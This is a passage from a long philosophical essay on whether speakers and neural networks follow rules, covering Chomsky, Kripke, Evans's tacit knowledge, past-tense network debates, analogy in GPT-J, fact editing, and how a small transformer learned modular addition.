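Cain, who defends Chomsky, admits that Chomsky answers Kripke's sceptical solution more directly than the sceptical argument. Scholz turns this into an objection. If Jones knows his language by being in a certain state, some fact about Jones should constitute his being in that state. Scholz thinks it reasonable to ask for a description of this fact that does not already use the idea of representing or following a rule. A grammar is not such a description, because it specifies only which rules Jones has, and the sceptic asked what it is to have a rule.

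Scholz considers two replies Chomsky could make. One is to deny that linguistic behaviour is correct or incorrect, as he seems to do with a child's "sleeped". Scholz answers that this confuses the status of a description with the status of what it describes. An anthropologist who records a community's moral code isn't moralising, but the code still forbids things. In the same way, if the child's rule adds "-ed" to every verb, then "sleeped" is correct *for her*, whatever adults say. Scholz argues that without some such standard, Chomsky could not distinguish competence from performance, because nothing would count as a slip.

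Chomsky can probably accept this standard without accepting any "ought". Saying that "sleeped" accords with the child's rule and "slept" does not only compares each word with a rule. He still needs a way to identify slips, and Cain supplies one from the philosophy of science. Many scientific laws hold only *ceteris paribus*, or other things being equal. A meandering river erodes its outer bank unless, say, someone has covered the bank with concrete. On this view, a speaker who loses track of a long sentence is like the river with the concrete bank, because her limited memory has interfered with her language faculty. Geologists can identify such interference although no one designed the river to erode anything, so Kripke seems wrong to suggest that we always need a designer's purpose to identify it.

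But Cain also counts damage to the language faculty itself as interference. To call a change in the faculty "damage" rather than the acquisition of a different rule, we have to know what its undamaged state was. Doctors can point to dead tissue after a stroke, but a small, permanent change in how someone forms sentences may come with no such sign, and then we face Kripke's question again.

The other option is to say that having a rule is a basic linguistic fact that nobody can describe in other terms. Scholz thinks this is hard to reconcile with Chomsky's claim that language is part of biology, because rules would then be unconnected to the chemical and physical facts about the brain. Cain answers that a linguist may attribute a rule without being able to describe its physical basis, since we don't ask this of other sciences. Gregor Mendel made progress in genetics before anyone knew about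 DNA, even though the truth of his theory depended on facts at that lower level.

This defends the linguist's right to make the attribution but doesn't explain what would make it true. Cain therefore proposes that a language faculty represents a rule if its output fits the rule and a common lower-level process operates whenever it behaves as the rule describes. The philosopher Gareth Evans had earlier proposed a similar structural test. Suppose a speaker always puts heads first. She has a single head-first rule if one process is at work in all her phrases, but several narrower rules that happen to agree if separate processes order her noun, verb and prepositional phrases. Her sentences are identical in both cases, so the difference in processes also gives Quine a fact that could distinguish two equivalent grammars.

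Cain extends the proposal to Kripke's point about finite dispositions. The gas laws determine the volume a given body of gas would have at any of infinitely many pressures, and nobody concludes that a finite body of gas cannot obey them. Laws about the language faculty could likewise have infinitely many consequences. Real gases depart from the simple law at high pressures, which weakens the example. Still, physicists have good reasons to prefer the simple law, together with an account of the departures, to a law that holds up to some arbitrary pressure and then changes. A linguist could have similar reasons for preferring a head-first rule without exceptions.

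Cain offers one way a system *could* represent a definite rule, but he does not claim to have refuted the sceptic. He assumes that people know the meanings of words, which Kripke's sceptic would dispute. He says that if scepticism on that scale is a problem for Chomsky, it is a problem for everyone. It seems reasonable for an empirical science to stop there.

A computational theory of mind might meet Scholz's demand more directly. She points to Jerry Fodor, who suggested that the brain has a built-in language, much as a computer has a machine code, and that having a rule consists in processing a sentence of that language. But a theorist then has to say what the language's symbols mean. If cows set off a symbol, and so do horses seen on dark nights, the symbol might mean "cow" and sometimes occur by mistake, or it might mean "cow or horse on a dark night" and never be wrong. Fodor called this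 the *disjunction problem*. Kripke's problem about Smith's mistakes has the same form. Scholz leaves open whether a computational theory can solve it.

### A prediction about time

Scholz also asks what it means to say that a speaker *uses* a grammar. In the 1960s psychologists had a clear answer, the *derivational theory of complexity*. In Chomsky's grammar of that time, a speaker derived a sentence from an underlying structure by applying a series of rules. According to the theory, a listener works back through the same rules, each taking one unit of time. Passive sentences such as "The ball was hit by the boy" involved one more rule than active ones, so they should take longer to understand. Some early experiments seemed to confirm this, but later ones found no correlation between the number of rules and the time people took.

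The failure showed that some part of the theory was wrong, which could be the grammar, the assumption that listeners work through it rule by rule, or the assumption that each rule takes the same time. In 1974 Fodor, Thomas Bever and Merrill Garrett gave up the rule-by-rule assumption and suggested that listeners use quick strategies to work out the structure of a sentence. Scholz objects that if any strategy at all can connect a grammar to a listener, evidence about listeners can no longer count against any grammar.

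In 1986, Robert Berwick and Amy Weinberg tried to tighten the connection by requiring the grammar and the *parser*, the procedure a listener runs, to allow the same sentences. They also required a simple item-by-item translation from the list of rules the parser applied to a list of the grammar's rules. The two lists can differ in length, so the timing results no longer refute the grammar. They argued that treating the grammar and parser as separate helps researchers locate a failure, because researchers can hold the grammar constant while they vary the parser or the assumed machinery of the brain.

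Scholz agrees that this is good method, but says that on this account the speaker uses the parser and not the grammar. Many different parsers translate into the same grammar, and they predict different processing times. If the speaker uses just one of them, Scholz sees nothing to gain from saying that the speaker also uses the grammar.

Chomsky had said in 1965 that a generative grammar is not a model of how speakers produce sentences or how hearers understand them, so he was not committed to the timing prediction. One could take a grammar to describe the structure that many parsers share. A claim about that structure can be true or false, but it is weaker than the claim that a person applies these rules in this order, and it needs less evidence. Scholz's argument shows that a linguist has to say which claim she is making. The same is true of an engineer who says that a network "uses" a procedure,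 because the network may produce the right intermediate results without carrying out the procedure's steps.

### A parameter that changes its value

McNally and McNally put Kripke's problem in Chomsky's terms. A man who has always spoken like other English speakers might suddenly say "I the book to John gave" and, when corrected, insist that he is going on as he always has. He may have set the head parameter in a deviant way, so that heads come first until a certain date and last afterwards, or first except when he is talking about books. McNally and McNally argue that any evidence Chomsky could offer for the normal setting would support the deviant one equally well.

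This is true of the man's past sentences, but Chomsky does not restrict the evidence to them. On his theory, the child's initial state allows only two settings, and neither depends on dates or books. Evidence for that theory comes from many languages and many children, and it counts against the deviant setting even though nothing this man has said rules it out. A brain that used the date to build phrases would presumably also need a mechanism for tracking it, which researchers could look for.

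The sceptic can make the whole theory deviant by supposing that every human being's initial state contains the strange setting. But one can do the same to chemistry, by supposing that benzene molecules are rings until next year and chains after that. Chemists don't doubt that benzene has a structure because of such a hypothesis. The sceptic's hypothesis is likewise an ordinary, if extreme, case of underdetermination, which Chomsky has already accepted. The objection is then reduced to Kripke's original demand for a fact that would justify the man in putting the verb first. McNally and McNally note that Chomsky may agree with Wittgenstein in rejecting that demand, but they think he would then have to explain competence without assuming that grasping a rule compels a particular use. A causal account like Cain's is an attempt to do that.

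### Searle's demand for causes

In a 1980 commentary on Chomsky's work, the philosopher John Searle argued that a set of rules could predict everything a speaker says and still not be the rules she follows. He wanted independent reason to believe that the rules functioned as causes. When a driver keeps left because he knows the law requires it, the content of the rule helps explain what he does. Searle thought Chomsky needed to give a similar account of how the content of an unconscious rule affects speech.

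Chomsky answered that a rule's causal role is just its place in the best theory of the speaker's behaviour. If that theory postulates a state that includes the rule, and uses the rule to explain what she says, we have all the reason we could have to call the rule a cause. He thought asking for more imposed a condition on linguistics that no one imposes on physics.

Chomsky's answer is only partly convincing, since the law of gravitation has the same place in the best theory of a planet's motion. He can say that his theory differs because it attributes a structured internal state to the speaker, while astronomers attribute none to the planet. That difference is real, but it means that he needs some reason beyond good predictions to think that the state has parts or processes corresponding to the rules. Searle was right to ask for this, although the evidence can be indirect. He seems to ask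 for too much if he also requires the rule's content to work as it does in the driver, who understands the rule and means to obey it. That requirement would exclude the instructions that Cummins's programs simply carry out.

Some of the disagreement is about the word "knowledge". Chomsky was willing to replace "know" with "cognize", his own term for the same relation, but which doesn't require the person to be aware of it. In a review of one of his earlier books, The New York Review of Books noted that even an infant who has not begun to speak "cognizes" grammar in this sense, and that Chomsky's rules "turn into physiology". The philosopher Peter Ludlow also thinks "knowledge" is a poor term here, because only people who have studied linguistics know the deeper rules in the usual sense. Changing the word doesn't affect Chomsky's hypothesis, because it concerns what is in the speaker's head,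 whether or not she can describe it.

### Wright on what speakers know

Crispin Wright, as Cain presents him, also makes two objections to Chomsky. The first is that people know what rules they are following without working it out from evidence, as a chess player knows how the bishop moves. If the rules of a language are a matter for scientific theory, it is hard to see how ordinary speakers could know them in this way. The second is that Chomsky treats a rule as already settling what to do in every future case. Wright thinks that what a rule requires depends partly on what its followers would judge under good conditions, much as what counts as red depends on what people would judge to be red.

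Cain replies that Wright is generalising from rules that people learn or invent. Chess players know their rules because someone told them. The rules of a game also leave some situations open, which referees and players settle as they arise. Linguistic rules have a large innate component, and children acquire them without instruction. It is therefore unsurprising that speakers cannot state these rules, and the rules do not need later judgements to complete them.

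Chomsky's reply to the first objection seems right about the head-first rule, which most English speakers have never heard of. But they do know without inference that "I the book to John gave" sounds wrong, and Chomsky has to explain that too. He would say that the state of the language faculty causes the judgement. This causal link explains why such judgements are usually reliable and why linguists can use them as evidence.

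The question about rails is harder. Most people reject the sentence about the mouse, the cat and the dog, and if their considered judgements helped to determine the rule, we might have to say that English does not allow it. Chomsky would say that the rule allows it and that memory fails. People tend to accept the sentence when they see it in writing and have time to work through it. This supports Chomsky here, but Wright could also call it a judgement under good conditions. The two views would differ only if speakers went on rejecting a sentence under the best conditions while the mechanism in their heads allowed it. Chomsky would then have to show that something else was interfering with their judgement, and without independent evidence of that, Wright's account would look better.

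### What the reply made possible in cognitive science

Behaviourists had wanted psychology to keep to observable stimuli and responses. Chomsky's position allowed psychologists to attribute unconscious rules to people whenever the best explanation of their abilities required it, without first finding the rules in the brain or hearing about them from the subject. David Marr, who studied vision, proposed in 1982 that researchers should separate the question of what a system computes from the questions of how it computes it and what it is made of. He gave Chomsky's theory of syntax as an example of a theory of what a system computes.

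Chomsky went further, holding that theories at this level were better established than theories of the brain. The course notes *Chomsky 1992 (part 2)* quote his claim that computational theories are the best-grounded scientific theories of language so far. According to the notes, if brain recordings differ between two kinds of sentence that a grammar distinguishes, Chomsky takes this mainly as a sign that the recording method works, because we understand the grammar better than the brain. Critics have often resisted this idea, and it does seem to protect the grammar too much, since a recording that failed to match could just as easily count against the method.

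With a trained network the situation is reversed, because engineers can inspect every part but usually have no established theory of what the whole computes. They can follow Chomsky in treating "it learned this rule" as a hypothesis about the network's internal state, but they cannot use his theory of the initial state, which excludes many strange rules before a child speaks. They would have to find out separately which rules a network's starting weights and training procedure favour.

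## Two speakers with the same sentences, and a network that learned the past tense

Chomsky allowed that a speaker may use one set of rules even though another would allow the same sentences, but he said little about what inside her would determine which set she used. Gareth Evans, the British philosopher whose structural test resembles Cain's, gave a more definite answer in his 1981 paper *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge*. He used an invented language whose sentences would all fit on one page.

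The language has ten names (*a*, *b*, *c* and so on) and ten predicates (*F*, *G*, *H* and so on). Every sentence combines one predicate with one name, so there are a hundred sentences. If *a* refers to John and *F* means "is bald", then *Fa* means that John is bald.

One speaker, the memoriser, might learn the meaning of each sentence separately. Another, the composer, might learn the twenty words and work out the meaning of each sentence from its parts. Both understand the same hundred sentences, so a linguist cannot tell them apart by asking what the sentences mean.

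The theory of the language that suits the memoriser has a hundred *axioms*, or basic statements, one for each sentence. The theory that suits the composer has twenty-one. Ten say what the names refer to, ten say what the predicates are true of, and the last says that a sentence is true if its predicate is true of whatever its name refers to. The axioms "*a* refers to John" and "*F* is true of bald things", together with this last one, imply that *Fa* is true if John is bald.

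Evans thought there was a fact about which theory a speaker tacitly knows, and that it lay in the causes of her understanding. Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, quotes his proposal. The composer has twenty internal states, one for each word. Two of these states help cause her understanding of any given sentence, and each state helps cause her understanding of all ten sentences that contain its word. The memoriser has a hundred separate states, one for each sentence.

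### Learning, forgetting and revising

Evans suggested two kinds of evidence that could distinguish the speakers without examining their brains. One is how they learn new sentences. Suppose a learner has heard *a* with several predicates and *G* with several names, but has never heard *Ga*. If she understands *Ga* at once, she is probably a composer, because a memoriser would have to learn it separately.

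The other comes from forgetting. If illness or injury destroys the composer's state for *a*, she loses all ten sentences about John at once. A memoriser could lose the same ten, but if she lost ten sentences at random, the chance of all ten sharing a name or a predicate would be about one in 866 billion.

Martin Davies, who developed Evans's account, saw that even this pattern of loss could mislead. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) describes his counterexample. A memoriser stores her hundred sentence meanings in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells, which depend on two kinds of nutrient. If the supply lines run along the rows and columns, a blocked line wipes out the meaning of every sentence containing a particular word. She then forgets exactly the sentences a composer would, although she has only stored a list. Davies traced the problem to the supply lines, which are not sensitive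 to the information in the cells.

He therefore added evidence from revision. Suppose both speakers learn that *a* now refers to Mary. The composer changes one thing, and her understanding of ten sentences changes with it. The memoriser with the grid has to rewrite ten cells, and the supply lines don't help her. The essay raises the question of why nobody could invent a similar story in which revisions also spread for the wrong reason. Somebody probably could, for instance by adding a mechanism that copies each correction along a row. But a mechanism that found every sentence containing *a* and changed its meaning correctly would be using information about *a*, so it would be less clear that the speaker was still only a memoriser.

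Davies turned the idea into a general requirement, the *mirror constraint*. The causal structure of a speaker's abilities must mirror the structure of the derivations in the theory we attribute to her. If the theory uses one axiom to derive the meanings of ten sentences, then one state of the speaker should help explain why she understands all ten.

This requirement can also separate theories that are much more alike than Evans's two. One can drop the twenty-first axiom by including the rule for combining words in each predicate's axiom, so that the axiom for *F* becomes "a name followed or preceded by *F* makes a true sentence if the bearer of the name is bald". The resulting theory has twenty axioms, and Davies asked in the title of a 1987 paper whether a five per cent difference could matter. It could matter, again, when speakers revise how they use the language. Suppose they start using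 sentences like *Fa* to say that John *used to be* bald. Someone with a separate state for combining words could make this change once, whereas someone with separate combining instructions for each predicate would have to make it ten times.

### Peacocke's level 1.5

In 1986, the philosopher Christopher Peacocke placed this kind of claim between Marr's first level, what a system computes, and his second, the algorithm it uses. The memoriser and the composer are alike at the first level because they assign the same meanings to the same sentences. Two composers may differ at the second level, if one looks up the name first and the other starts with the predicate, but they still rely on the same twenty pieces of information about words.

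Peacocke called this intermediate description *level 1.5*. It specifies the information an algorithm draws on but not the order of its steps. Scholz's objection about grammars and parsers looks less serious at this level, because several parsers can draw on the information in one grammar. A claim at level 1.5 still needs causal evidence.

### Wright's objection, and whether this is knowledge

Wright accepted that data about learning and loss would be significant, but doubted that they supported the composer's theory. A theorist could keep the list of a hundred meanings and add a claim about causes, such as "a single brain state is involved in understanding every sentence that contains *a*". The addition describes the same causal structure without saying that *a* refers to John. Wright saw no reason for the twenty-one axioms to be about meaning if they are meant only to reflect causal structure.

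He also noticed that Evans posited only twenty states for a theory with twenty-one axioms. On Evans's account, someone with the right states for the names and predicates already understands their combinations, so the axiom about combining words describes nothing further. The theory with twenty axioms seems to fit Evans's speaker better, and we can check this using Davies's point about revision.

The philosopher Alexander Miller answered the larger objection. According to *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?*, he argued that if a theory must deliver the right meanings for whole sentences to be satisfactory, it is a theory of meaning, whatever the content of its axioms. That seems a fair but partial answer. Wright's list with causal notes also doesn't explain why the state involved in all the sentences containing *a* contributes John to each of them. A theorist who adds that explanation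 has more or less restored the axiom.

Wright preferred to begin with information processing. He suggested explaining how pigeons find their way home by first writing a program that could turn what a pigeon senses into directions, and then finding out how the bird embodies it. He saw no reason why each item in the program should correspond to one brain state. This caution is useful because a network may spread one piece of information over many units. But different programs could send a pigeon along the same route, and to tell which one the bird embodies, we would need to compare each program's structure with the causes of the bird's behaviour. Wright's proposal therefore seems to need some form of mirror constraint too.

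Evans did not think that tacit knowledge was ordinary belief. A rat that once fell ill after eating a certain food will avoid it, but a person who believes the food is poisonous can also keep the food from her family, feed it to an enemy or take small doses to build up resistance. The composer's state for *a* is more like the rat's, because it only helps her understand and use sentences containing *a*. Davies's list of differences from ordinary knowledge, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language*, includes this isolation from other uses. It also includes the speaker's lack of conscious access to what she tacitly knows, and the possibility that she has only a tacit grasp of the concepts in it.

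*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* concludes that such states are not knowledge of any kind, since they have no connection with the speaker's reasons. Using a different word for them, such as Chomsky's "cognize", would not change the causal claim. But anyone who infers from "the system tacitly knows this" that "the system can use this for any goal it has" needs further evidence.

### A network that learned the past tense

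In 1986 the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland published *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, which described a network that turned the sound of a verb, such as "walk", into the sound of its past tense. English was a good test because most verbs add "-ed", while about 180 are irregular, many of them in loose families such as "sing–sang" and "ring–rang". Children sometimes say "goed" and "sleeped", and the usual explanation was that they had learned the "-ed" rule and applied it too widely.

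The network connected each of its 460 input units to each of its 460 output units, with no layers in between, for a total of 211,600 weights. It had no way to line sounds up in a row, so Rumelhart and McClelland represented their order by breaking each word into overlapping triples. "Came" becomes word-start–*k*–*a*, *k*–*a*–*m*, and *a*–*m*–word-end. Each unit stood for a more general version of a triple, such as one kind of consonant followed by one kind of vowel and then a nasal. A fixed procedure turned verbs into these features, and another turned the network's output features back into words. Whenever an output unit was wrong, training adjusted the weights leading to it from the active input units.

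Training began with ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular. After ten passes through these, Rumelhart and McClelland added 410 more verbs, 334 of them regular, and trained the network for another 190 passes. At first it did well on verbs like "come". When the new verbs were added, its output shifted toward forms like "comed", but it later recovered. Children's performance on irregular verbs also gets worse before it gets better. On 86 verbs that were not in the training set, the network got about 92% of the output features right for regular verbs and about 84% for irregular ones.

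Nobody had given the network a rule for adding "-ed" or a list of exceptions. Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that a child's speech could follow regular patterns without an explicit rule in her head. In Quine's terms, her behaviour would fit the rule without being guided by it.

### Pinker and Prince's case

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince replied in 1988 in *On Language and Connectionism*. They agreed that the network had no rule for the past tense, but thought this was why it failed as a theory of how children learn the tense.

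Part of their evidence was how the network handled new verbs. A high score on features can hide wrong words, because a single wrong feature may spoil a word. The network failed to produce the correct past tense for about a third of the new regular verbs. For "mail" it produced something like "membled", and for "tour" it produced "toureder". A child who has the rule can add "-ed" to a verb however it sounds, because the rule applies to any verb stem. The network had nothing that stood for "any verb stem", so it had to rely on how much a new verb sounded like the verbs it had been trained on.

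Pinker and Prince also objected to how the network represented words. In Oykangand, an Australian language, *algal* ("straight") and *algalgal* ("ramrod straight") contain exactly the same triples of sounds, so the network could not tell them apart. It also had to give "ring" and "wring" the same past tense because they sound the same, although people say that a bell rang and that someone wrung out a cloth. Pinker and Prince added that the network could easily learn to reverse the sounds of every word, which no human language does to form a tense.

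The dip in performance could also be explained by a sudden change in the training data. The share of regular verbs jumped from 20% to 80% just before the mistakes appeared. Pinker and Prince argued that the proportion of regular verbs children hear or know does not jump in this way, so the network's mistakes could have had a different cause from the similar mistakes children make.

These objections are strong against the 1986 network as a model of children, but they don't all bear on whether it had learned a rule. The problem with *algal* comes from the coding of the input, and a network that had learned a rule could have the same problem. "Membled" is harder to interpret. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, point out that Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance applies in both directions, since a system may give good answers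 without competence or bad ones because of a limitation elsewhere in the system. Someone could therefore blame "membled" on the procedure that assembled words from the output features. Millière and Buckner add that such excuses need independent support, so a defender would have to show that the output features were those of "mailed".

Davies's mirror constraint allows a more direct test. If the network has one rule for regular verbs, some common factor should produce the past-tense endings of verbs as different as "walk", "beg" and "mail". The network's design makes this unlikely, because each output unit adds up contributions from the verb's input features, so the endings of "walk" and "beg" depend on largely different weights. Verbs with similar final sounds share more weights. The network may therefore have learned something closer to several narrow regularities, such as "a verb that ends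 like *walk* ends in *t* in the past", than to a single rule.

Many regular verbs do share a cause in the network's output units for a final *t* or *d*. Disabling those units would remove the endings from "walked" and "begged" together, but it would also affect "kept" and "felt", which are irregular. Similarly, the memoriser says all hundred of her sentences with one mouth, and an injury that stopped them all wouldn't show that she has a single axiom. A shared cause supports an attribution only if it carries the information that the attribution mentions.

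Calling the network a memoriser in Evans's sense would be just as misleading, since a list has no entries for new verbs and the network often got those right. Evans's example offers only two clear kinds of speaker, and the mirror constraint alone would class the network with a list, because both lack the common factor. We need at least one more category, for systems that handle new cases according to their similarity to old ones.

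*Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990) contrasts two ways a theory of competence might relate to a network. In the first, which it attributes to the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, the theory describes an idealised part of the network's behaviour, but the network doesn't use the information in the theory to produce that behaviour. In the second, a system, or one aspect of it, embodies the theory. "Add *-ed*" seems to relate to the 1986 network in the first way. Pinker later proposed that people have both a rule and an associative memory for irregular verbs, in which case part of a person would embody the rule.

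### Rules and analogies in later networks

Some of Pinker and Prince's complaints apply to the networks of 1986 but not to later ones. In 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell trained a network that reads a verb one sound at a time and writes its past tense one sound at a time, so it doesn't need triples. It gave the correct form for about 99% of regular verbs it had not seen in training. They also found that its preferences for the past tenses of invented verbs correlated with people's.

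Maria Corkery, Yevgen Matusevych and Sharon Goldwater repeated this comparison in 2019 with many copies of the network that differed only in their random starting weights. The correlation with people's answers varied a good deal between copies, and even the combined results matched those answers less closely than an older rule-based model did. So two networks with the same design and the same examples may extend a pattern differently, as the unit trained on doubles did. Almost perfect scores on regular verbs are little help in telling how a network extends the pattern, because a rule and an analogy usually produce the same past tense for those verbs.

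Valentin Hofmann and colleagues designed their study *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) around this difficulty. They looked at how four kinds of English adjective become nouns. Those in "-able" nearly always take "-ity" ("available", "availability") and those in "-ish" nearly always take "-ness" ("selfish", "selfishness"). Adjectives in "-ive" and "-ous" vary, as in "sensitivity" but "effectiveness", and "curiosity" but "nervousness". A rule and an analogy can predict different nouns for the kinds that vary.

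Hofmann and colleagues tested GPT-J, a language model whose training text is public, so they could fit two much simpler models to the same words GPT-J had learned from. One forms rules from those words and applies the most reliable rule that covers a new case. The other stores the words and compares a new case with each of them, giving more weight to the more similar ones. They then gave all three models invented adjectives such as "friquish" and "cormasive", and compared the endings the simpler models chose with GPT-J's.

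Both simple models matched GPT-J equally well on the regular kinds, as expected, but the analogical model matched it much better on "-ive" and "-ous". GPT-J's preferences also depended on how often individual words had appeared in its training text, even in the regular kinds. We would expect this if traces of particular words influence the result, because a system that had formed a rule and set the examples aside would not be affected by those frequencies.

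Hofmann and colleagues say their findings refute the hypothesis that GPT-J uses rules for these nouns. The findings are strong evidence against the kind of rule that the first simple model learned. Excluding every rule is harder, because a system might apply a rule while familiar words also influence its confidence. The evidence for the analogy is also entirely behavioural. Researchers have not found a separate store of adjectives that GPT-J uses, so the claim that it compares a new word with stored examples is still a hypothesis about what its weights do. Evans would want to know which abilities change together when someone alters those weights.

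### Budding on tacit knowledge in language models

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, takes up that question with GPT-J, though about facts and not word endings. She starts from three conditions that Davies set in 1990 for a network to have tacit knowledge of a rule:

- *Semantic description*: the network's inputs and outputs have to mean something.
- *Causal systematicity*: where several pairs of input and output share a pattern of meaning, a single mechanism has to be at work in all of them. This is the mirror constraint applied to a network.
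- *Syntactic structure*: the inputs that share the pattern must also share some physical property that engages that mechanism.

Her example is a network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". If it has tacit knowledge of where the Eiffel Tower is, one internal factor should cause its answers to both "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to". If it has memorised each sentence separately, altering what produces one answer should not change the others. Budding regards such interventions as an answer to Quine's question about equivalent grammars.

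Davies thought that networks would fail the condition of syntactic structure. A symbolic program can use the same symbol for "coffee" wherever the word occurs, but a network may represent it by slightly different activations in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". If those activations share no exact property, nothing guarantees that they will engage the same mechanism.

Budding thinks an exact match isn't necessary. A language model first turns each word into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. She proposes that inputs with similar meanings need only have similar embeddings, provided that the model then processes them in the same way. The change is reasonable, since an organism's nerve cells presumably don't respond identically each time either. But it makes the condition much easier to meet. Rumelhart and McClelland's network also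 gave similar representations to similar-sounding verbs, and that did not give it a common mechanism for the past tense. Budding's proposal therefore depends almost entirely on causal systematicity.

For that, Budding turns to experiments that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022. They disrupted the model's activations until it no longer gave the right answer, then restored them a few at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. The results pointed to certain layers in the middle of the model, at the last word of the subject (the "Tower" in "Eiffel Tower"). Meng and colleagues then changed the weights in one such layer so that the model would place the Eiffel Tower in another city.

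The change also affected the model's answers to differently worded prompts. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Berlin, the model described passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way there. The edit mostly left unrelated facts unchanged. If it had moved every monument to Berlin, it would not have isolated a factor specific to the Eiffel Tower. Budding calls this compelling but preliminary evidence that GPT-J meets Davies's condition.

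She gives several reasons for caution. Some edits failed to spread to paraphrases and others changed facts they should have left alone, perhaps because the same units contribute to many different outputs. Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that edits elsewhere worked about as well as edits in the layers the first experiment had picked out. So being able to change an answer by editing a certain place doesn't show that the model normally gets the answer from there. Similarly, we could make the memoriser say that John lives in Berlin by giving her a new, insistent instruction, and learn little about where she had stored his old address.

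A model can also learn a fact without learning a general rule. If a single factor causes its answers however we ask where the Eiffel Tower is, the model does more than memorise separate strings of words. But it might still store the locations of a thousand monuments as a thousand separate facts, as Evans's memoriser stores a hundred. To attribute a rule like "add *-ness* to adjectives in *-ish*", we would need a factor that works across different adjectives, including invented ones. A researcher could look for one by changing GPT-J's weights so that "selfish" became "selfishity", and then checking whether "friquish" became "friquishity" too. If only "selfish" and a few similar words changed, the result would support Hofmann and colleagues' explanation by analogy. If every adjective in "-ish" changed and other adjectives did not, the result would be good evidence for a rule, even though GPT-J's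 answers before the intervention were the same in both cases.

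## A small transformer that learned modular addition

GPT-J learned from a huge body of text, so anyone checking whether it uses a rule has to guess which rules to test for. It is easier to start with a small network trained on a single task that people understand completely. Researchers have studied modular addition, which is adding numbers the way a clock does, more closely than any other such task.

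If a meeting starts at 10 o'clock and lasts three hours, it ends at 1. So on a clock, 10 + 3 = 1, because the hour hand starts again after twelve hours. Addition *modulo p* works the same way on a clock with p hours, numbered from 0 to p − 1. We add the two numbers and subtract p if the total is p or more. For example, 50 + 70 is 7 modulo 113, because 120 − 113 = 7.

### From memorising to generalising

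In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small *transformer*, the kind of network that language models use, to add modulo 113. Its input is a sequence such as "50 70 =", and it outputs a score for each of the 113 possible answers. The one with the highest score counts as the network's answer.

Each number has its own embedding, which starts out random, so nothing in the network initially represents 50 as adjacent to 51. An *attention* layer combines information about the two numbers at the equals sign, in proportions that depend on the numbers. A layer of 512 ordinary units processes the result, and a final set of weights turns the units' activations into scores.

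There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on a random 30% of them, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. The network soon got all the training pairs right, but did badly on the test pairs for thousands of further passes through the training data. After around 10,000 passes, its accuracy on the test pairs rose to nearly 100%. Alethea Power and colleagues first reported such late jumps in 2022 and called them *grokking*.

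A table of 3,830 memorised sums would explain the early results, but it would have no entries for the other 8,939 pairs. The network must have contained something other than such a table by the end of training.

### Adding with angles

Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights what the network had learned. If the 113 numbers are spaced evenly around a dial, we can add a and b by turning a hand by the angle for a, then by the angle for b, and seeing where it points. The network can represent an angle by its cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle.

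The embedding first turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the *frequency*. If k is 1, the numbers go once around the circle in order. If k is 14, each step from one number to the next is 14/113 of a full turn, so the numbers go around 14 times before returning to the start. No two numbers land on the same point, because 113 is prime.

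The attention layer and the units then combine the two angles, using identities from school trigonometry:

- cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
- sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Adding 113 to a number turns the hand through a whole number of circles, so 120 and 7 have the same angle. The network therefore doesn't need to subtract 113 when the total is too large.

Finally, the network compares this angle with the angle of each candidate answer c:

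- cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

Since cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed for each candidate c, the network can store them as weights and do the calculation as a weighted sum. A cosine is largest, at 1, when its angle is zero, so the candidate equal to a + b modulo 113 scores highest. The network does this for several frequencies at once and adds the results. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

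For 50 + 70 at frequency 14, the number 50 is at 70.1° on the circle, with cosine 0.34 and sine 0.94. The number 70 is at 242.1°, with cosine −0.47 and sine −0.88. The identities give

- cosine of the sum: 0.34 × (−0.47) − 0.94 × (−0.88) = 0.67
- sine of the sum: 0.94 × (−0.47) + 0.34 × (−0.88) = −0.74

These are the cosine and sine of 312.2°, the position of 7 on this circle, so 7 gets the highest possible contribution, 1. But 112 is right next to 7 and gets 0.998, so a little noise could make the network choose 112 instead. The other frequencies prevent this by arranging the numbers differently. The table shows what each frequency contributes to four candidates if all five count equally.

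| Frequency | 7 (correct) | 8 | 112 | 104 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.99 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.97 | −0.42 | −0.65 |
| Total | 5.0 | −2.0 | 1.4 | 2.6 |

The answers 104 and 23 tie for the highest score of any wrong answer, and the correct answer scores well above both. The real network gives each frequency its own coefficient, so its scores differ somewhat from these.

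### The evidence for this procedure

Nanda and colleagues first looked for regular waves in the network using a *Fourier transform*, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Any list can be rewritten this way, but most lists need many waves. The embeddings contained significant amounts of only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and later parts of the network made significant use of only five of those.

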